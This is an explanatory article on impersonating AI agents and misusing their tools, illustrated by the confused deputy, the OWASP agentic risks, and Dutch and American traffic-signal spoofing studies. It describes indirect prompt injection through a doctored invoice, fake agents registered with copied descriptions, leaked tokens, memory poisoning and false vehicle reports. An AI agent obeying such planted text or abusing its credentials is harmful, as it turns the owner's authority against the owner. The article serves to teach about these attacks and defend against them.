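# Impersonation of AI agents and misuse of their tools

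## How agents act, and two ways to attack them

An AI agent is software that observes, decides and acts towards a goal, using a learned model, usually a large language model, to make the decisions. While a chatbot only returns text to the person who asked, an agent can also call tools. A tool is anything the agent can use to act or fetch data, such as a database query, an email account, a payment service, or a command to a robot or to the roadside computer that switches traffic lights. The agent's owner has to give it accounts and permissions for these calls to succeed, and attackers want the authority that these provide.

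Attackers can target AI agents in two ways. In agent impersonation, the attacker passes as a trusted agent, user or vehicle. In tool misuse, a genuine agent uses its tools, within its permissions, for a purpose its owner did not intend. The two attacks call for different defences because of how an agent handles an ordinary request.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a small firm has an agent that handles invoices, and the bookkeeper types, "Pay the caterer's invoice that came in this morning." The bookkeeper has already signed in with a password and a code from a phone, an identity check called authentication. The program that surrounds the model then assembles one long text from the firm's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the bookkeeper's request and any notes the agent has kept from earlier work.

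The model takes in this text and produces more text. Part of the output follows a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its parameters, such as an inbox search with the caterer as sender and today as the date. The surrounding program, not the model, picks out this part and makes the call. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, calls this component the action controller. It breaks the model's plan into executable steps and checks before each action that the operation is legitimate.

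The tool then runs with the agent's credentials, usually an access token, which lets whoever holds it use a service with set permissions. The mail server checks whether the token covers reading this inbox. Checking what the holder is allowed to do is called authorisation. The server has no information about the bookkeeper's request or the reason for the search.

The email and the attached invoice come back as text, which the program adds to everything the model has received so far. The model uses this longer text to choose the next call, a payment, and copies the amount and the account number from the invoice. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) stress in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that a corrupted input can change an agent's decision, the decision can change something in the world, and the result comes back as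 the next input. When a standalone language model goes wrong, it has usually only produced bad text, and the harm stops there unless a person or another program acts on it.

The system verifies identity at two points on this path, when the bookkeeper signs in and when a service examines the token, and mostly assumes it in between. No step establishes who wrote the invoice or whether a tool's description comes from its real maker. The payment service confirms that the token is valid, but not who wanted the payment made. If the request had come from another agent, the invoice agent might well have accepted it because it arrived through the usual channel. Baek and colleagues warn that relying on implicit identity in this way makes impersonation and unauthorised delegation possible, and that long chains of delegation can hide who originally approved an action.

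### A false speaker or a wrong purpose

An attacker who wants the firm's money could pose as the firm's purchasing agent and send the invoice agent a message approving a payment to a new supplier. This is impersonation, because the payment would be proper if the purchasing agent had sent the message.

The same attacker could instead send an invoice under their own name, with small print telling any software that processes it to make a second payment. The bookkeeper, the agent and its token are all genuine, and the payment is within the agent's limits. This is tool misuse because only the payment's purpose is wrong. Checking the sender of every message would expose the false purchasing agent but find nothing wrong with the invoice. Authorisation does not help much either, because the agent's job is to pay invoices.

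One attack can use both routes. John Sotiropoulos co-leads work on agents at OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker copies a genuine agent's published description of itself and uses it to register a fake agent. The other agents accept the fake and send it their coordination messages, which the attacker can read or alter. The attack begins as impersonation and becomes tool misuse as well when genuine agents use their own tools to act on the altered instructions.

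### The confused deputy

The classic account of tool misuse is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an event from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy called it a nearly true story, with inessential details changed.

The program at fault was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. Anyone who used it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare had also set up the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in the system directory that held the compiler. It therefore gave the compiler a licence to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name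 to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had the licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The user chose the file, but the compiler wrote to it using its own authority. Hardy located the fault there. The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one a given request relied on. It should have used the licence to write the statistics and the user's own rights to write the debugging output, in which case the request to write the debugging output would have failed.

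The obvious fixes do not work. If the compiler refused to write files outside the user's own directory, people could not send output elsewhere, which they had good reasons to do. If it refused to write to the system directory, it would block users who had legitimate access, and that directory did not yet have its name when the programmers wrote the code. Banning only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two.

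An access list would not have helped either. Such a list records who may write to each file, and the operating system checks whether the program making the request is on it. UT Austin's *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a variant in which the compiler itself updates the billing file. The list for that file includes the compiler but not ordinary users. When a user names the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the system allows the write because the compiler has permission. Taking the compiler off the list would stop the billing. In the original story, a stricter list could have let the compiler write to the statistics file but not the billing file. That would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it instead. Hardy left the general proof to the reader as an exercise, with a reminder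 that the statistics file needs protection too. His own solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it.

Ever since, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority has been called a confused deputy. The invoice agent fits this description closely, because the attacker's document supplies the account number and the agent's token supplies the authority. The agent is more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect. The Tymshare user could choose only the file, because programmers had fixed what the compiler would do with it, but the text a language model reads can also determine which action it takes.

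### Why planted text can become an instruction

Prompt injection is text planted in something a language model reads, which the model treats as an instruction. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the agent's own input. In indirect injection, the attacker owns or supplies outside material that the agent fetches, such as a web page, an email or a database entry. The doctored invoice is an indirect injection. This form suits tool misuse especially well, because the user is honest and passes every sign-in check. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that also conceal the instruction from people, either in the hidden parts of a web page or as an unnoticeable disturbance in an image or a recording.

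The weakness comes from the way a language model takes its input. Software first splits all text into tokens, short pieces that each have a number, and the model uses the whole sequence to compute which token should come next. The firm's standing instructions, the bookkeeper's request and the caterer's invoice all go into that sequence. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the standard architecture, which has no separate channels for commands and for material to process. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the owner's instructions priority. But training only makes the model likely to follow that priority, and an attacker can search for wording that gets it to do otherwise.

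Conventional database software can enforce a firm boundary between commands and data. A programmer can send a query with gaps in it and supply the values for the gaps separately. The database engine then treats those values only as data, even if one of them spells out a command.

It is hard to give an agent the same protection without making it less useful. The bookkeeper wants the agent to act on what the invoice contains, including the amount, the due date and the account to pay, so some direction has to come from the document. Zhang and colleagues note that designs that enforce a hard separation give firm guarantees, but the agent loses some of its ability to interpret instructions in light of what it finds, and developers have to rebuild much of the system around the model. The same confusion can arise without an attacker. Chhabra and colleagues note that a badly worded request from an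 honest user may accidentally override an agent's standing instructions.

To show how often planted instructions work, Zhang and colleagues cite AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on simulated tool-using tasks. These indirect injections led GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to make malicious tool calls in up to 47.7 per cent of attempts. The figure is a poor guide to what an attacker would achieve against a current product, because the model is several generations old and the tasks were simulated, but it does show that such attacks often worked on a leading model of the time.

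### What an attacker wants to know, and to change

Much of the data that passes through the loop is itself valuable to an attacker. An agent's decision data is everything it receives, weighs and decides, including its inputs, plans, records and outputs. For the invoice agent, this covers the emails, standing instructions, tool descriptions, its notes on suppliers and the payment log.

Some of this information, such as customer details, is worth stealing for its own sake, and the rest helps in planning an attack. Baek and colleagues list the leakage of an agent's instructions and policies as a separate threat, because knowing the workflow and authorisation rules allows more precise attacks later. If the firm's instructions let the agent pay anything under €1,000 without asking a person, an attacker who has read them can send a bill for €990 to avoid review. Copies of old messages would also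 help an impersonator by showing how the purchasing agent usually words its approvals.

An attacker who can change an agent's decision data may not need to tamper with the model. Baek and colleagues point out that altering the agent's goal, its record of progress or the limits on its behaviour can redirect everything the agent does next, even while its reasoning stays coherent. If the agent has a long-term memory, the effect can outlast the original contact. In Sotiropoulos's example, text crafted to enter the long-term memory of Google's Gemini assistant could still shape its answers weeks later.

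### The OWASP categories and a disputed line

OWASP's list has become a frequent reference for security teams, who need common names for these attacks. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025 as the 2026 edition, which was still current at the start of December 2026. Three of the ten categories bear directly on impersonation and tool misuse: Tool Misuse (ASI02), Identity & Privilege Abuse (ASI03) and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Planted text that changes an agent's aim has its own category, Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), so a single prompt injection attack can easily fall under two headings.

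Sotiropoulos illustrates each category with a constructed example. In the tool misuse example, an agent has a tool that accepts plain-language requests to delete old records. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its email tool to send a summary and the affected data to an outsider. Each call stays within policy, but the sequence of calls causes harm.

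In the example of identity and privilege abuse, a programming assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, a service where developers store code. During a handover, the token leaks to a coordinating agent that should have fewer rights. An attacker then sends that agent a request, and the agent uses the token to make a private collection of code public. The third category, insecure communication, covers messages between agents that an attacker can forge, alter or replay because nothing verifies the sender or the content. This category includes the fake agent with the copied description.

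The evidence for the three risks is uneven. In their post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that none of the ten risks is theoretical. They cite an incident of tool misuse involving Amazon Q, Amazon's assistant for programmers, but none of identity abuse or insecure messages between agents. The research is similarly uneven. Of the 22 experimental studies that Baek and colleagues examined in detail, 16 tested single agents, so they could not cover one agent impersonating another.

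Authors also disagree about how to classify the confused deputy. Sotiropoulos uses the term for the GitHub example, and so places it under identity and privilege abuse. Yet Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, a software vendor's guide to the tool misuse category, applies that category to an agent that stays within its authorised privileges but uses a legitimate tool unsafely. Hardy's compiler did the same, so the confused deputy could also count as tool misuse. Zhang and colleagues treat confused deputy and tool abuse as separate classes of threat, while Baek and colleagues place tool abuse under privilege escalation. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, place both the impersonation of users and agents and tampering with tool calls under communication compromise.

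Part of the trouble is that "permission" can mean what a system allows or what its owner intended. In the GitHub example, the coordinating agent acted within its permissions in the first sense, because the token was valid and the service accepted it, but exceeded them in the second, because its owner never meant it to have that token. The terms also overlap. "Confused deputy" describes how an attacker gained the use of someone else's authority, and "tool misuse" describes what happened to the tool, so the same incident can be both. Anyone comparing attack counts from two of these taxonomies first has to check which definition each one uses.

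## Traffic lights that give way to false ambulances and bicycles

A traffic light is a simple agent that someone can fool by impersonating a vehicle. Its signal controller, a roadside computer, detects traffic, chooses which movements get green and switches the lamps accordingly. It follows rules written by engineers and uses no language model. According to the Algorithm Register's *(intelligent) Traffic Control Installation*, an official description of the newer Dutch lights, the controller decides in real time without human intervention, though people set limits such as the maximum green time. Dutch authorities classify these lights differently. That entry lists them under "other algorithms", while Limburg's entry, the Algorithm Register's *(Intelligent) Traffic Control Installation (iVRI)*, lists the same kind of installation as a high-risk AI system.

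The traffic light controller grants requests from certain vehicles, so an attacker who can pass as one of them can get a green light. Prompt injection would not work, because the controller does not process instructions in ordinary language.

### How a vehicle asks for green

Most traffic light controllers detect traffic through wire loops in the road surface and push buttons. A loop registers that a vehicle has arrived but cannot distinguish an ambulance from a delivery van, so emergency vehicles need another way to identify themselves.

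The Netherlands has had a system called KAR (*korteafstandsradio*, or "short-range radio") since 2005. It lets emergency vehicles and buses send a message to a receiver at the junction. The controller then gives the vehicle's direction an earlier green and holds conflicting traffic at red. Rijkswaterstaat, the national roads agency, requires the specification of each of its junctions to include a KAR identity and a set of check-in and check-out points, where a vehicle signals that it is approaching and then that it has passed.

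The newer lights, which the Dutch call iVRIs, also take requests over the internet. They came out of Talking Traffic, a partnership of public authorities and app makers, and Belgium has built its own connected lights on the same standards. *The role of C-ITS in reducing emergency service travel time* (Smets, 2025), a master's thesis at Hasselt University, describes how a priority request works. A cloud service tracks the emergency vehicle's position by satellite and generates the request as the vehicle nears a junction. A validator runs basic checks on the request and passes it to the software that plans the signal timings. A separate component switches the lamps and prevents unsafe combinations. Once the vehicle crosses the stop line, another message cancels the request and the normal sequence resumes. In Belgium a vehicle can send its request up to five minutes ahead.

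The controller gives emergency services absolute priority, interrupting traffic from other directions, but accommodates requests from buses, lorries or groups of cyclists only where possible. Even an ambulance has to wait for the clearance time, the pause that lets the junction empty before the next green.

Cyclists request a green light through a phone app that reports their approach. The light may then turn green sooner or stay green a little longer, much as if the rider had stopped to press the button at the crossing.

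### A copied ambulance signal

Alwin Peppels, a Dutch security researcher, showed in 2024 that the older radio system would accept a signal from a false ambulance. Peppels built a device that mimics the emergency services' transmitters and used it to turn a real traffic light from red to green, according to DutchNews.nl's *Ready, steady, hack*. This was a demonstration, not a criminal attack, and Peppels presented it at the One Conference in The Hague on 2 October that year.

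The equipment was simple. Heise's *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030* mentions a software-defined radio, a general-purpose radio whose signals are set by software. It also reports that the method can affect several junctions at once and works over long distances. Those distances were often several kilometres, according to Autoblog.nl's *Tienduizenden stoplichten in Nederland hackbaar tot minstens 2030*, which relays the original investigation by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws.

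In the terms of the previous section, KAR has authorisation without authentication. The controller has rules about which vehicles may interrupt the cycle, but it takes the vehicle's identity from the message, so a copy of an ambulance's message has the same effect as the original.

An impersonator could use KAR messages to stop the cross traffic, at several junctions if the radio reaches them, but the reports contain no evidence of greens on all sides. A KAR message requests a green that the controller could properly give to an ambulance, and Dutch traffic lights have a separate safety control that sets them flashing if conflicting directions get green together. Heise's opening image of a hacker who turns every light in a city green at the touch of a button goes further than the demonstration supports.

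According to Autoblog.nl, RTL reported that no software update would remove the weakness and that the authorities would have to replace the lights physically. Heise reports that the vulnerable receivers often sit in their own roadside cabinets, so crews can leave the traffic lights standing, although the cost is still considerable. Vehicles' transmitters would have to change too, because a receiver that required proof of identity would not respond to any ambulance or bus that could not yet supply it. The road authorities would have to change receivers and transmitters together or run the old and new systems side by side, and an attacker could use the old system for as long as it still worked.

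Experts told RTL that replacing tens of thousands of lights would take until 2030. The phase-out began in 2016, according to *IT en OT living apart together*, an opinion piece by Jochem van Lierop, the technology chief of a Dutch IT company. It was therefore already eight years old when some coverage gave the impression that Peppels's work had prompted it.

By spring 2026 the changeover was far from complete. DutchNews.nl's *App to give cyclists faster green lights at junctions* (2026) reported that a few thousand smart lights were in operation, close to 350 of them in Zuid-Holland, and that the older ones were due to stay in service until 2030. The share already replaced cannot be calculated by comparing this figure with RTL's tens of thousands, because the smaller number probably counts junctions, while RTL's seems to count individual lights spread over thousands of junctions. Limburg's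 register entry, last changed in June 2025, still listed its installation as in development, with a start date of January 2026.

### Bicycles that did not exist

The newer lights do not respond to Peppels's radio trick, but researchers had already manipulated some of them over the internet. In August 2020 Rik van Duijn and Wesley Neelen, founders of the Dutch security firm Zolder, sent false reports of bicycles to real traffic lights. *Hacking Traffic Lights* (van Duijn and Neelen, 2020), the summary of their talk at the DEF CON security conference, reports affected lights in more than ten municipalities. Van Duijn said at the time that over a hundred lights might have the flaw.

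They examined two cycling apps from different suppliers. The first belonged to what looked like a trial site, where an extra lamp lit up whenever the system recognised a cyclist, so it was easy to see whether a false report had worked. The phone sent a standard traffic message that included the road user's type, position and speed. The system sensibly responded only to moving cyclists, but it relied on the same phone to show movement, so false positions passed the check.

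The second app, which covered lights in ten municipalities, was even simpler to exploit because its cloud service required no authentication and a single false report was enough to influence a light. After such a report, the cyclists' light turned green immediately if the junction was empty, or sooner than it otherwise would have if other traffic was present.

Zolder's *Hacking the traffic light of the future* explains that both systems treated each new connection as a new cyclist, so one computer could pose as an unbroken stream of bicycles. Security researchers call false identities under one attacker's control Sybil identities. Because a single cyclist has little influence over a junction, an attacker has more influence by faking a steady flow of them.

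Even a steady flow had a limited effect, which Zolder compares to that of a person standing at the crossing and pressing the button all day. The controller shortened the wait only as far as its settings allowed, and the protection against conflicting greens stayed intact. The researchers could turn the car lights red as a side effect of the cyclists' green, but could not turn the car lights green on demand. In the first app, they also changed the road user's type from cyclist to tram before the message left the phone. This does not show that a junction would have treated the phone as a tram, and Neelen said they had no indication yet that anyone could pose as other kinds of road user. Neelen added that posing as an ambulance would be more serious.

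The researchers did not test the attack at scale either. Zolder labels its illustration of cycle lights turning green all over a city as fictional. DutchNews.nl's *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* (2020) quotes Neelen as saying that they had not tried sending virtual bicycles to a crossroads from several directions. Zolder judged that the immediate result would be annoyance, but allowed for an indirect effect on safety because people who work with these systems had told the firm that annoyed road users are dangerous.

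The operators' reply dealt mainly with collisions. A spokeswoman for Talking Traffic said the apps could not have given green lights to traffic from more than one direction at once, as the researchers had also found. Her statement does not address their complaint about disrupted traffic. The partnership nevertheless took the apps offline to improve them, and the developers later rebuilt the system.

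The suppliers could have guarded against this from the start. The message standard in the first app supports digital signatures, which let a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it, but Zolder found that the suppliers either did not use the standards' security measures or used them incorrectly. The firm also conceded that a complete solution would not be easy, because a traffic light must rely on what road users report.

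A new app, *Da's zo gefietst!* ("That's an easy ride!"), began to replace the older regional ones in April 2026. Five provinces are developing it, and three more are connected. Its makers promise that nobody can trace its contact with a traffic light back to a person or device. This is good for privacy but makes it harder to guard against invented crowds, since the obvious way to prevent someone from using one phone to simulate fifty is to recognise the phone. Cryptographic credentials can in principle prove that a rider is registered without identifying the rider, but the makers' public assurances cover only tracing and don't address false cyclists. Providers of intelligent transport services also face legal duties under the new Dutch Cybersecurity Act. The infrastructure minister expected the act to take effect from the second quarter of 2026 (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat,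 *Mobiliteitsbeleid*, 2026).

### What a false request costs other drivers

The published accounts of the two demonstrations give no waiting times. Waiting times from genuine priority requests are a reasonable substitute, because the controller takes green time from the same drivers whether or not the ambulance exists.

Smets simulated this for the Tiensepoort, a large junction on the ring road of Leuven in Belgium. The model used real peak-hour traffic volumes and signal programs. Emergency vehicles always entered from the same road and then turned left, turned right or went straight on. With priority, their average travel time through the modelled area fell from 75.33 to 47.45 seconds.

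Giving the emergency vehicle priority delayed other drivers by very different amounts. Those on the same road as the emergency vehicle were barely delayed, because they shared its green light. On one of the conflicting roads, the Tiensesteenweg, journeys took about 15 to 17 seconds longer, while on another they took only one to three seconds longer. Drivers turning right out of the Tiensestraat were delayed most, by 47.56 seconds on a journey that already took over three minutes. Smets attributes this to the layout of the junction. Queues on the three roads without priority grew by an average of 13.44 metres, or about two car lengths.

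The thesis reports an average delay of 8.84 seconds, which it describes as excluding the emergency vehicle's road. But the number matches the average of all twelve movements in the results, including the three from that road. The nine conflicting movements alone average about 12 seconds.

These figures are averages from a simulation of one busy junction at peak hours. They don't measure the effect of a single request, but they do suggest the scale. If a hundred drivers each lost 12 seconds, they would wait 20 minutes in total, but each delay would be so short that most of them would probably never suspect an attack. The same request at night might delay nobody. A false bicycle should normally do less harm than a false ambulance, because bicycles have only conditional priority.

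After a real ambulance passes, its request ends and the queues can drain, but an impersonator can repeat the request as soon as the cross traffic starts to move, which could keep the queues from draining. Smets did not model repeated requests, or a real ambulance arriving on a conflicting road while the controller is serving a false one. In the second case, the real ambulance might lose some of the half-minute that priority is supposed to save it.

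Field results suggest how much someone could gain by impersonating an emergency vehicle. Smets cites a 2025 study in Ghent that used logs from connected traffic lights to check which signal equipped emergency vehicles met on arrival. At seven of the eight junctions, the light was green for nearly 98 per cent of passages on average. At the eighth, which had a technical fault, it was green for about 83 per cent. Some of those lights would have been green anyway, so the figures overstate the effect of requesting priority.

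### Why the radio trusted its senders

The reasons for leaving KAR messages unauthenticated are not well documented, but speed is probably one of them. Smets calculates that a request at the Leuven junction must arrive at least 20 seconds before the vehicle, to allow for a five-second minimum green and 15 seconds for pedestrians to clear the road. At 60 kilometres an hour, the vehicle is then 333 metres away. A modern computer can check a signature in a tiny fraction of that time, so the check itself adds little delay today. A bigger worry is that the check could fail because an ambulance's digital key has expired or a junction has missed an update, leaving the crew at a red light with a patient on board. A designer who fears that more than an occasional prankster will accept some false requests rather than risk rejecting real ones.

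Authenticating vehicles would also have been expensive. Somebody would have had to issue keys to every ambulance, fire engine, police car and bus, renew them, and cancel those of stolen or scrapped vehicles, across many separate organisations. In 2005 the threat may not have seemed serious enough to justify the expense. Dave Maasland, a security expert, told RTL that KAR was one of many systems from a time when the digital world was not yet hostile.

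Roadside equipment stays in use after the assumptions behind its design no longer hold. Van Lierop notes that this general kind of operational machinery has to last 30, 40 or even 50 years, and its owners budget accordingly. Switching KAR off early would remove the vulnerability, but it would also take priority away from emergency crews wherever the new system had not arrived. Smets cites an estimate of 37,900 crashes a year involving emergency vehicles at European junctions, which is a strong argument for keeping even an insecure form of priority until a better system is in place.

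Van Lierop is also wary of the replacement, and argues that each added layer of sensors, apps and data links gives attackers more to exploit. The two Dutch demonstrations partly support this. Peppels had to be within radio range of a junction, whereas van Duijn and Neelen could have sent their false bicycle signals from anywhere in the world. But Talking Traffic could take the faulty apps offline within days of the disclosure, or even before it, while crews have to replace the KAR receivers on site.

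## One vehicle's false reports to an adaptive traffic signal

A digital signature would have stopped Peppels's copied ambulance signal, but not a driver whose car correctly signs false reports of its position. An adaptive traffic signal plans its green lights from the positions and speeds that nearby vehicles broadcast, so a false report can influence it. The attacker does not have to request priority or pose as anyone else. This is tool misuse, and it is also impersonation when the attacker invents extra vehicles.

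Researchers have run these attacks in traffic simulators, although the system they studied most, I-SIG, had already controlled real junctions.

### How I-SIG plans its greens

The US Department of Transportation sponsored the design of the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG). Engineers tested it at junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, and found that it cut total delay by 26.6 per cent. After these tests, in 2018, Chen, Yin and colleagues published the first detailed study of its security, *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*.

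Suitably equipped cars broadcast their position and speed up to ten times a second, and a roadside computer picks up the messages from about 300 metres away. Before each plan, it estimates when every car will reach the stop line. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal*, give the formula:

estimated arrival time = distance to the stop line ÷ speed

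A car 150 metres away at 15 metres a second is due in 10 seconds. A car that has stopped counts as already waiting.

I-SIG sorts the cars by arrival time and by movement. A typical junction has eight movements, a left turn and a straight-on stream from each of four directions. A signal plan handles them in alternating stages, first the four movements of one road and then the four of the other. The software estimates how long each car would wait and looks for the plan with the lowest total. It uses dynamic programming, which works through the problem stage by stage and stores the best results so far, so it doesn't have to test every combination of green lights. I-SIG carries out only the first stage of the chosen plan, then takes a new snapshot of the traffic and plans again.

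The planner can in principle look as many stages ahead as it needs to serve every car, but it has to finish within the shortest permitted green, usually five to seven seconds. The developers told Chen and colleagues that planning three stages took their roadside computers more than three seconds, so the developers set the limit at two, which gives each movement only one green per plan. If no plan can serve every car, the software first keeps the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, then compares their delays. The two-stage limit seemed to do little harm, because in normal traffic two-stage plans caused only 6.5 per cent more delay than five-stage plans.

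Many cars do not broadcast. The US government expected it to take 25 to 30 years for 95 per cent of vehicles to have the equipment, and until then I-SIG has to estimate the vehicles without it. In each lane, it finds the farthest broadcasting car that has stopped, assumes a solid queue from there to the stop line and allows 6.56 metres per vehicle. One car that reports standing still 200 metres back can therefore make I-SIG plan for about 30 vehicles.

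### What a certificate proves

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the American design for securing vehicle messages. The system issues digital certificates to each car, which uses them to sign every broadcast. Receivers check the signature before acting on the message. To make cars hard to track, each one has many pseudonymous certificates and switches between them, for example every five minutes. If a car misbehaves, an authority can put it on a revocation list, and other devices then reject its messages.

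Medam (2026) points out in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* that a valid signature shows that a message came from an enrolled device, but not that its content is true. Brecht and colleagues listed properly signed false messages among the threats, but left detection to algorithms that were still in development. The risk assessment behind their design assumed that messages would only trigger warnings to drivers. The main danger it identified was that drivers would switch the equipment off after too many false warnings, and it did not cover traffic management.

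Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls one car and that the certificates work perfectly. The attacker tampers with the car's equipment, which is feasible for an owner with unlimited access to it, and falsifies only the reported position and speed. The car could be parked at a nearby petrol station, because I-SIG checks only that the reported position is on its map of the junction.

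### The last vehicle advantage

The researchers took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic, each typically with about 100 cars. For every snapshot, they tried each arrival time and movement that a false report could contain, and kept the most damaging combination. With the standard two-stage planner and every car equipped, these false reports increased delay in 99.9 per cent of the snapshots, by an average of 68.1 per cent. That more than cancels the system's benefit. If I-SIG cuts 100 hours of delay under the old signals to 73.4, a 68.1 per cent increase brings the total to about 123.

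The most damaging false report was almost always of a car arriving very late. Chen and colleagues call this the last vehicle advantage. In a simplified example, the last real car on the main road will cross after 15 seconds, and 12 cars are waiting on the side road. The lights take 5 seconds to change, so the side road should get a green light after 20 seconds.

The attacker now reports a nonexistent car on the main road, 200 metres away and moving at 5 metres a second, so it is due in 40 seconds. The plan contains only one green for the main road, and the planner avoids leaving any car unserved, so it holds that green until second 40. The side road waits until second 45. Each of the 12 drivers there waits an extra 25 seconds, for a total of 300 seconds.

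A planner that could give each road two greens would avoid this. It would switch to the side road at second 20, clear the 12 cars in about 24 seconds and return to the main road at second 49. The late car would wait 9 seconds, but everyone else would avoid 300 seconds of delay.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they let I-SIG plan further ahead. The advantage shrank most sharply at four stages, where every movement gets a second green. With five stages, the most damaging report increased delay by only 11.5 per cent on average. Much of that increase came from reporting a car on a movement where nobody was waiting, which made the controller give an empty lane at least the minimum green.

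A real attacker could not test every option, because a full search took about eight minutes on a laptop and the traffic would have changed by then. The researchers allowed five seconds for the decision and found that four well-chosen trials were enough against the two-stage planner. They then modelled a real junction, using traffic volumes they counted from an hour of video. Attacking every plan for an hour in this model raised total delay by 66.7 per cent.

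### A longer plan and a bigger jam

Upgrading the roadside computer so that it could plan five stages instead of two made the attack worse when some cars did not broadcast. The attacker reported a stopped car at the far end of a lane, and I-SIG wrongly estimated that the space in front of it was full of vehicles. With 75 per cent of cars equipped, an hour of such attacks increased total delay by 181.6 per cent, while the late-vehicle attack on the two-stage planner increased it by 61.7 per cent.

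The five-stage planner did worse because it can postpone a car to a later green to lower the total delay. Under continuous attack, it postponed some cars several times. Queues overflowed the short left-turn lanes and blocked the straight-on lanes beside them. The planner then counted more than 80 cars going straight on, many of them imaginary, and gave the left turn only the minimum green time, which let too few cars through to clear the blockage.

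In one run, the blockage began after about 19 minutes and kept returning until the end of the hour. Of the nearly 600 vehicles that arrived in that period, about half needed almost three minutes for a trip that normally took 28 seconds, and 22 per cent needed over seven minutes. The 68.1 per cent figure came from the two-stage planner with every car equipped, so it should not be combined with these.

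Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had I-SIG's source code. Huang and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their simulated attacker recorded the vehicles' broadcasts and the signal timings that followed, then used these records to train decision trees to imitate I-SIG. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. When the trees controlled the lights in place of I-SIG, delay was only 1.5 per cent higher.

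With its help, one false car per plan increased total delay by 19 per cent. A second attack, which used up to ten false cars to inflate the number of approaching vehicles, increased total delay by 23 per cent. In both attacks, the false reports could change only the length and order of the green lights. The conflict monitor, the American counterpart of the Dutch safety control, still guarded against conflicting green lights.

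### A controller that learned from experience

I-SIG's planner follows rules that engineers wrote. Other controllers use reinforcement learning, in which software tries signal choices in a simulator, gets a score for the results and gradually learns to favour the choices that score well. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, October 2026) describes how such a controller responds to false reports.

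The researchers simulated a real junction in Cologne with four approaches and two controlled lanes on each. For each of the eight lanes, the controller receives the queue length and the time the first vehicle has waited, 16 inputs in total. Every ten seconds it selects one of eight signal phases, each a set of movements that can safely have a green light at the same time. When the phase changes, three of the ten seconds are yellow. Training rewarded the controller for reducing queues and waiting times. The researchers then froze it so that it would not keep learning during the attacks.

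The controller worked well without an attack, with an average wait of 5.3 seconds compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable.

The attacker is on one approach and sees only that approach's four inputs and the phase the controller selects. The attacker can add fake vehicles to the approach's two reported queues, but cannot hide real vehicles or alter reports from the other roads. Saleh and colleagues calculated all waiting times from the true traffic in the simulation.

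| Attacker's method | Average wait with up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Average wait with up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random additions to the queues | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Additions chosen with an imitation of the controller | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Largest allowed queue every time | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Full knowledge of the controller, same limits on reports | 17.0 s | not given |
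| Full knowledge, free to change any input | 56.4 s | not given |

The two attackers with full knowledge come from a separate set of runs, in which the imitation reached 16.4 seconds.

The false queue works because the controller gives more green time to the road that seems busier. With ten false vehicles per lane, the imitation attack raised the attacker's share of green time from 46 to 66 per cent. The average wait rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other three approaches and fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's own. The effect persisted when the researchers increased or reduced traffic by 20 per cent.

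The frozen controller was among the more vulnerable. When Saleh and colleagues trained five others in the same way, the imitation attack raised their average wait to 11.9 seconds. Even with 20 false vehicles per lane, the original controller did better than the fixed timetable. A single false car eliminated I-SIG's whole advantage, though the two studies used different junctions and measured delay differently.

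### Why knowing the controller added so little

An attacker with complete access to the controller did no better than one who knew nothing about it and always reported the largest queue allowed. Under the limits on reports, the only useful attack is to claim more vehicles on one's own road, and anyone can guess that this attracts more green time. A search with full knowledge and the simple guess therefore both produced false queues at or near the maximum. Random additions did less damage because they did not consistently add as many vehicles as the limits allowed.

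The attacker who caused 56-second waits had to break these limits. It could raise or lower all 16 inputs and so hide real queues on other roads from the controller, which a transmitter on one approach cannot do. Saleh and colleagues include the case to show how much protection comes from restricting what an attacker can report.

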